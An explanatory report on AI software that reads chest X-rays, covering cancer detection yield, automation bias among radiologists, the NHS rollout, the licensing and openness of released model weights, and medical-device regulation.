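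Besides any gain in speed, software that checks every X-ray might find a tumour in someone who came in with a broken rib. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports a study of this idea at 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. Daniel Kvak, the chief technology officer of Carebot, a Prague company that makes such software, presented the study as abstract 144RO at a European Society for Medical Oncology congress.

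Between January 2025 and August 2026, software analysed 494,688 routine X-rays, whatever the reason for taking them. Radiologists reviewed the images, and an external panel re-examined those the software had flagged. They selected 4,288 examinations for follow-up, and 209 of these led to a new diagnosis of cancer, or one for every 2,367 X-rays analysed and every 21 examinations selected.

Finding each cancer took more work than the figure of 21 follow-ups suggests, because the 4,288 are those left after human reviewers checked the flagged images. If the software flagged 5% of all X-rays, for instance, the reviewers would have looked at about 118 flagged images for each cancer. Follow-up could include a CT or PET scan, a biopsy, or a bronchoscopy (a camera passed into the airways). The harm to the roughly 4,000 people without a new cancer depends on how many of them had each of these.

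It is also uncertain how many of the 209 cancers were found because of the software, since the study had no comparison group and radiologists read these X-rays too. "Previously undiagnosed" means that nobody knew about the cancer before the X-ray, but a radiologist working alone might still have found it. The yield also doesn't show how many cancers were missed. LungIMPACT recorded about 6 lung cancers per 1,000 X-rays, 14 times the rate in this study, but its patients had been to their doctors and the trial counted every lung cancer diagnosed during follow-up.

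The best argument for the approach is that the Czech screening programme would not have invited many of these patients. Of the 189 whose data allowed the comparison, 45.5% were outside its age range of 55 to 75. The evidence that the cancers were caught early is weaker. Among patients with a first diagnosis of lung cancer, 44.1% had stage I to III disease, compared with 29.3% of patients whose cancer was already known or treated. Known cancers have had more time to spread or return, so a fairer comparison would be with new patients at hospitals without the software. More than half of the first diagnoses were presumably at stage IV, when the cancer has already spread to other parts of the body.

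### Dismissing correct flags

A correct flag helps only if the reader believes it. In LungIMPACT, the software and the final report disagreed about at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that called for action in 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which appears to include the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.)

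Many of the software's flags were wrong. Among the X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed, the software flagged 458 pneumothoraces, and the experts confirmed 11. Counting the X-rays on which they fully agreed would improve that ratio, but the 447 false alarms would remain. Readers said they dismissed most false flags quickly, which limits the extra work, but someone who dismisses flags all day may also dismiss a correct one. Woznitza and colleagues call this the "cry wolf" phenomenon.

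They also divided the 558 patients with lung cancer by whether the report and the software had found anything abnormal on the X-ray.

| Report | Software | Cancers | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

The 53 patients in the third row are the ones who might have benefited if the reader had trusted the software more. They account for nearly a tenth of all the cancers, and their diagnosis took more than two months longer than when both the reader and the software called the X-ray abnormal. But "abnormal" here means any finding, so the software may have flagged an enlarged heart and missed the tumour. The investigators know of only a few cases in which the reader was definitely wrong.

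### Accepting wrong answers

Readers can also err in the other direction through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. This bias is hard to measure in routine care because nobody knows what the reader would have decided alone. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) therefore used fake software in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, so that they could control when the software was wrong.

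Six radiologists each read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked without software in the first session. In the other three, they saw each image labelled "Normal" or "Abnormal" and were told that the labels came from a real product. In fact, a researcher had chosen the labels and made 12 deliberately wrong, marking four cancers as normal and eight cancer-free images as abnormal. The team excluded one radiologist who had doubted the cover story.

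| Session | Cancers missed, of the four labelled normal | False alarms, of the eight labelled abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Output kept in the patient's record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Output deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Output kept, with a box around the suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists missed cancers that they had usually found without the software's help. They were slightly less likely to follow a false alarm when they believed that no record of their disagreement with the software would be kept. They missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, although the software had drawn no boxes on the images showing those cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other images saved effort, which left the radiologists more attention for images without boxes. Practice is another possible explanation, because the session with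 boxes always came last.

The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is uncertain. Five radiologists read four images each per session, which gives only 20 readings, and the interval around the 33.0% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. The eight cancer-free images must also have been hard, since the radiologists wanted a scan for about half of them even without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger experiment with mammograms that had a similar result. When the software's suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

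On the other 78 images, the software was right and the radiologists were more accurate with it than without it, so its errors don't show that it did more harm than good overall. The wrong "normal" labels led each radiologist to miss at most about one extra cancer (30 percentage points on four images). The software correctly flagged 41 other cancers, and raising detection among those by 3 percentage points would have made up for the extra misses. An improvement of 6 to 8 points on the 37 healthy patients it labelled correctly would have offset the false alarms.

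Other reader studies also find a net gain. Woznitza and colleagues cite two. In one, with 6,006 X-rays, software raised radiologists' AUC from 0.861 to 0.886. In the other, with 2,568 X-rays, it raised their AUC from 0.71 to 0.81, but the software alone reached 0.96, so the radiologists must have rejected a lot of correct advice. Both studies used old images, and at least some such studies include more disease than a hospital would normally see.

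That difference matters for automation bias. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 41 of the 49 "abnormal" labels were right, so readers had good reason to trust the software. If only 0.6% of patients had lung cancer, as in LungIMPACT, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 5 X-rays correctly and 177 wrongly in every 1,000. Readers in routine care may learn to distrust "abnormal". They have less reason to doubt "normal", which would almost always be right, but the few wrong "normal" labels would be missed cancers. The experiment and the trial may therefore both show accurately how readers behave, with the mix of patients determining which mistake they make more often.

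### The rollout in the English NHS

In June 2023, the government set aside £21 million for chest imaging software in England. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, studied the programme through interviews, meetings and documents. It covered 66 trusts according to their study and 64 according to NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* page. The trusts belong to regional imaging networks, which chose the products. Of the ten networks in the evaluation, nine wanted software for X-rays and one for CT scans. Nine planned to use it to look for signs of cancer, eight to sort patients by urgency and five to spot misplaced feeding or breathing tubes. None planned to let it report alone. Staff were trained to make their own assessment before looking at the output, which should reduce automation bias if busy readers keep doing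 so.

The trusts were due to start using the tools in December 2023. The first began in spring 2024, and 24 of the 66 trusts were using them by November 2024.

Buying the software caused much of the delay. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues) describes networks of hospital trusts that received between four and nine bids each and then had to answer objections from the losing companies, some of which brought legal challenges. The networks could not sign contracts on behalf of their trusts, so in some regions every trust signed its own. Each trust then had to approve the safety and data protection documents, connect the software to its own image archive and train its staff. Many of the people responsible did this on top of their clinical work, and those without a project manager had the most trouble.

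The count had reached 43 trusts by June 2025. A year later, the Department of Health and Social Care reported in *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) that half of England's trusts had the tools, and promised £20 million to reach the rest by 2029. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), which includes a July interview with NHS England's head of AI diagnostics, puts the count at 64 trusts, with the tools used on one in three of the country's chest X-rays.

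It is much less clear what patients have gained. The delays left Ramsay and colleagues unable to study how staff used the tools in practice, and they did not interview patients. They also found that several of the most important outcomes would be hard to measure at all:

- **The stage of cancers at diagnosis.** This requires a link between radiology records and the cancer registry, which many trusts do not have.
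- **What happens after a disagreement.** Following up patients whose reader and software disagreed would be one of the best tests, but a live system does not easily capture those cases.
- **Value for money.** Most of the necessary figures need more time, and hospitals that are clearing a backlog will have distorted ones.

Even reporting times are difficult to interpret, because trusts changed other things at the same time. Some reorganised their reporting or introduced new computer systems, and lung cancer screening was expanding. In some places, backlogs and reporting times had started to fall before trusts switched the software on. Trusts may also adjust the software's threshold in the first months to limit demand for CT scans, which changes the number of positive results for reasons unrelated to the patients.

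Smaller evaluations have had the same problem. Woznitza and colleagues describe a Scottish evaluation in which the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after a hospital introduced chest X-ray software. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a staff member to guide patients through the system, and the cost rose by £3.59 per X-ray.

The government's main figure also compares an average with the time for the hardest cases. The Department of Health and Social Care cites early data in which radiologists analyse scans in an average of four days with the software, "compared to eight days for the most complex cases previously". An average over all scans would normally be shorter than the time for the most complex ones, with or without software. LungIMPACT is better evidence because it compared similar patients over the same months. It found that reports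 were ready 13 hours sooner, with no detectable reduction in the time to treatment. It tested only the sorting, so finding out whether readers detect more cancers with the software would require a trial in which half of them work without it.

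## What is released, under which terms, and who answers for it

The manufacturer of a commercial chest X-ray tool must monitor it in use and correct dangerous faults, but a research group that publishes a network's weights normally takes on no such duty. A hospital can study published weights much more closely than a commercial product, but if it uses them on patients, it may have to take on the manufacturer's duties itself.

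### Degrees of openness

Releases described as "open" differ a lot in what outsiders can do with them. With only the code, outsiders can see how the developers trained a network, but they have to train it again to use it, which for X-Raydar would take about 1.7 million labelled X-rays. With the weights, they can run the trained network. The training data would let them look for wrong labels and shortcuts, and the test data would let them check that their copy reproduces the developers' results.

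To use a network in patient care, a hospital needs permission under both the copyright owner's licence and medical-device law. The licence sets out what others may do with the files. A licence that allows clinical use does not satisfy medical-device law, and the hospital must still follow the licence if a legal exemption applies.

The table compares X-Raydar and Ark+ with three other releases, all of which include code. Google's *CXR Foundation* is the model card for a later version of the encoder that Glocker and colleagues audited. *TAIX-Ray* provides trained networks and the bedside X-rays used to train them. Ecosyste.ms' *torchxrayvision* reproduces the documentation of TorchXRayVision, the Python library described earlier.

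| Release | Weights | Data | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Raydar | Download | 29,756 annotated reports and 979 annotated exams, but not the training images | Non-clinical evaluation only |
| Ark+ | On request, through an online form | Public datasets, which users get from their owners | Arizona State University's own licence; patents pending |
| CXR Foundation | Download | One of three training datasets is public | Research and commercial use, but nothing that could make Google a device manufacturer |
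| TAIX-Ray | Download | Full dataset | Non-commercial use |
| TorchXRayVision | Download | Public datasets, which users get from their owners | Open-source library |

Ma and colleagues call Ark+ "fully open" in the title of their *Nature* paper, although users have to request the weights through a form. The form does give the team a list of people to warn if a fault is found. *RadVLM*, a model with seven billion weights that answers questions about chest X-rays, is available only to users with approved credentials on PhysioNet, the site that also distributes MIMIC-CXR. Deperrois, Matsuo and colleagues (2025) trained it on over a million pairs of images and instructions.

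TAIX-Ray is the most complete of the five. According to AuntMinnie's *New x-ray dataset helps clinicians develop pathology detection AI*, it includes structured reports, patient demographics and a fixed split into training, validation and test images, so another team could retrain the network and compare results fairly. The weights on the *TAIX-Ray* page from Truhn Lab for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine carry a Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use. This does not in itself exclude clinical use, but it is unclear how the restriction would apply to a hospital that charges its patients.

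Outsiders cannot check the training data counts for CXR Foundation because two of its three datasets are private. Its model card gives a total of 821,544 training X-rays, but the figures for the three datasets add up to 893,588. The difference may have a simple explanation, such as images that Google left out of one training stage. One dataset's count of "patients" is also probably a count of images.

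X-Raydar's terms conflict with its developers' hopes for it. Its project page suggests using the network to prioritise urgent cases or as an automated second reader. AuntMinnie reports that the team hoped free access would speed up adoption in hospitals, and that it built the web portal partly for health systems with few resources. But the University of Warwick prohibits clinical and commercial use of the portal. A clinic without a radiologist can therefore try X-Raydar on old images but may not use it to decide who needs treatment.

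### How complete most releases are

Most published networks are harder to test than these five. Vrettos, Papadaki and colleagues (2026) built *OpenRad*, a searchable catalogue of open radiology models from papers published up to December 2025. They started with 5,239 records and had 2,398 papers about models after removing duplicates, irrelevant papers and papers about datasets. They excluded 704 that shared neither code nor a model. This left 1,694, or 71% of the papers about models, of which 233 concern chest X-rays.

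That 71% is an upper limit on the share with usable weights, since code alone was enough for inclusion. The catalogue marks which entries have weights, but the paper gives no total. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology*, found that only 13 of 113 deep-learning studies (12%) in leading radiology journals had shared their models. *Radiology* was the only one of these journals that required authors to share code. Of its 21 deep-learning studies, 14 shared code but only two shared the model, so requiring code is evidently not enough to give outsiders a network they can test.

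Even when the weights are available, users may have no way to tell what they are for. Sayed223's *chest-xray-classifier*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has a 31-byte description that gives only the name of its licence, Apache 2.0. It doesn't say which findings the model detects, what data it was trained on or how to prepare an image for it. The licence is more permissive than X-Raydar's, but X-Raydar is far easier to evaluate.

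### What outsiders can do with the weights

A hospital with the weights can test the exact network it intends to use on its own patients, and recalibrate it. It can keep the file and repeat the test on the unchanged network years later. It can also examine the network's internal values. Grad-CAM needs the internal feature maps, and the search for hidden groups among pneumothorax patients needed the values just before the final layer.

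Until November 2024, users could access Google's encoder only through an online interface, which took images and returned lists of features. Glocker and colleagues were able to find differences between groups of patients using these features. However, RSNA's *Chest Radiography Foundation Model (as studied for bias)* notes that the closed weights ruled out any method of reducing bias that involves changing the encoder.

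The same limit applies to accuracy. If the encoder produces nearly the same features for a clear lung and one with a small effusion, no final layer trained on those features can reliably separate them. Someone who has the encoder's weights can retrain it on examples of small effusions.

An interface also requires the hospital to send its images elsewhere. Google released the weights partly because many users told it that their data could not leave their institutions, according to *Helping everyone build AI for healthcare applications with open foundation models* (Thelin and Kirmizibayrak, 2024). X-Raydar users can either upload images to a portal, which deletes them after four weeks, or run a downloaded copy without sending images anywhere.

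These advantages depend on someone testing the models and correcting errors. X-Raydar's weights are public, but its only published outside test probably went wrong, and nobody has yet corrected that test.

### Copies that nobody tracks

A manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault can contact its customers and withdraw the product. The developers of an open network can publish a correction, but they usually don't know who is running the network. TorchXRayVision was downloaded 9,591 times in one month, but automated installations inflate such counts, so the number of people and hospitals using it is unknown.

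The library's documentation warns that some of its networks' outputs are untrained and "will predict randomly". Every network in the main family has 18 outputs, one for each finding, but most of the networks learned from datasets that label only some of those findings. The warning needs to stay with the weights, because someone who copies them into another program without it could show doctors a meaningless score for a fracture. There seems to be no published case of a patient harmed this way, but without monitoring such a case could easily go unnoticed.

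Some licences are meant to give developers control after release. Under Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), anyone who passes on CXR Foundation must include the restrictions and mark any files they have changed. Google can end the agreement if a user breaks it or if a regulator might treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. The user must then delete every copy, including networks derived from the original. This is close to a right of recall, but it protects Google's legal position more directly than it protects patients, and Google can use it only against users it knows about. Microsoft warns that the medical imaging models in its catalogue are not meant for clinical settings as they stand, and gives users "sole responsibility" for checking the outputs and obtaining any approvals.

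Fine-tuning creates another problem, because the changed network may not perform as it did when tested. Fine-tuning takes little equipment. The published network *medgemma cxr auditor* was made by adapting a 4.3-billion-weight version of Google's MedGemma in one pass through the training data on a single graphics processor. This changed both the part that processes images and the part that writes text, so earlier tests of MedGemma's accuracy do not apply to the new network.

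The evidence that fine-tuning can damage a chest X-ray network is indirect. Further training can make a network lose what it learned earlier, and Ark's cycling is meant to prevent this. Even a uniform shift in the scores can make an old threshold useless. Nobody seems to have tracked fine-tuned copies of an open chest X-ray network in hospitals, so it is unknown how often fine-tuning causes such damage in care.

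**Leakage of training data** is a third risk. Networks often fit their training images slightly better than new ones, so someone who already has a patient's X-ray can check whether the network's loss on it is unusually low. Suppose 60% of training images and 50% of other images pass this check. If a patient had an even chance of being in the training data, passing the check would raise that chance only to about 55%. A successful attack on X-Raydar would reveal that the patient had a chest X-ray at one of six hospitals, while an attack on a network trained only on patients with HIV would reveal that the patient has HIV.

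Recovering a training image itself would be worse. Researchers have extracted near-copies of training images from some image-generating models. A classifier does not output images, so extraction should be harder. There seems to be no published case of anyone recovering a recognisable patient's X-ray from the finished weights of an open chest X-ray classifier. Models that write reports may carry a greater risk because they could repeat phrases from their training text. Google (2022) prohibited users of its original interface from generating information that could identify anyone. Such a rule may deter honest users, but it does not make extraction harder.

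### When a download becomes a medical device

In the UK, the EU and the US, whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose. Weights published for research are not normally a device, but software that a hospital builds with them to help diagnose patients normally is. A "research only" notice does not change this, because it describes the developer's purpose, not the hospital's. Developers cannot rely entirely on the notice either, because the EU's definition of intended purpose also covers promotional material. A page that recommends a network for urgent cases could therefore be evidence of a medical purpose, even if another page calls the network non-clinical.

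The **EU's** Medical Device Regulation places most software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher. The manufacturer then needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the evidence and the company's quality system. Article 5(5) makes an exception for devices that a hospital or other health institution makes and uses itself, so a hospital could in principle build one around open weights. Among other conditions, the hospital must

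- keep the device within the same legal entity and not make it on an industrial scale;
- run a suitable quality management system and meet the general safety and performance requirements;
- justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance;
- publish a declaration about the device, review experience with it and correct any problems.

The condition about equivalent devices is a serious obstacle for chest X-ray networks, since hospitals can buy many competing products. A children's hospital might be able to argue that those products perform poorly on its patients. Saving the licence fee would not satisfy the condition. Even a hospital that met every condition could not use X-Raydar in patient care without Warwick's permission.

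The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including medical devices that a notified body must assess. The 2024 text applied these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the date to 2 August 2028. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones. A device made under Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation does not go through a notified body, so it may fall outside the high-risk category.

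**Great Britain** still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the newer EU regulation. The regulator, the MHRA, has treated devices that a hospital makes for its own patients as outside the 2002 regulations, because the hospital does not place them on the market. This is more permissive than the EU exemption, though the government has said it intends to add requirements. An NHS trust that supplied its version of a network to another trust would lose the exemption. NHS safety standards also apply to clinical software, whether a trust buys or builds it.

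In the **US**, Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016, but not software that analyses medical images. A company selling a product built on open weights would normally need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The US has no direct equivalent of Article 5(5). It exempts licensed practitioners from registering devices that they make or alter solely for their own practice, but it is unclear how far this extends to a large hospital.

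### What a cleared product has

In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, reportedly one of the first products of its kind built on a foundation model. The underlying model was trained on a large and varied collection of chest X-rays, but according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the cleared product detects and locates only four categories of findings: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities of the mediastinum or the roots of the lungs, and abnormalities of the pleural space. X-Raydar scores 37 findings, and no regulator has cleared it for any of them.

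*Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes DeepHealth's product as an adjunct, meaning it assists the reader and does not report alone. DeepHealth has to keep a quality system, investigate complaints and report certain serious incidents to the FDA. It may need a new clearance to add a finding, even if the foundation model already detects that finding well. A version with European approval, built on the same model, reads more than 2.8 million examinations a year, which exceeds the 2.5 million studies collected for X-Raydar from 13 years of NHS records. A fault in the shared model could therefore affect many patients, but DeepHealth knows its customers and can contact them.

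Clearance is limited evidence that a tool benefits patients. DeepHealth used the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, but does not require a trial showing that patients do better. The four tools in the Danish study were also commercial products, and they raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.

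The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS in England on which treatments and technologies to use, also wants more evidence for products already on the market. NICE's *Approach to evidence generation* says that most of the chest X-ray tools it considered had no studies under way that would fill the gaps in their evidence. NICE asks companies how they will detect falling performance (including in particular groups of patients), who will be told about it, and whether anyone independent reviews the changes. A hospital that runs an open network would have to answer these questions itself, but unlike most buyers of a commercial tool, it could examine the weights when something went wrong.
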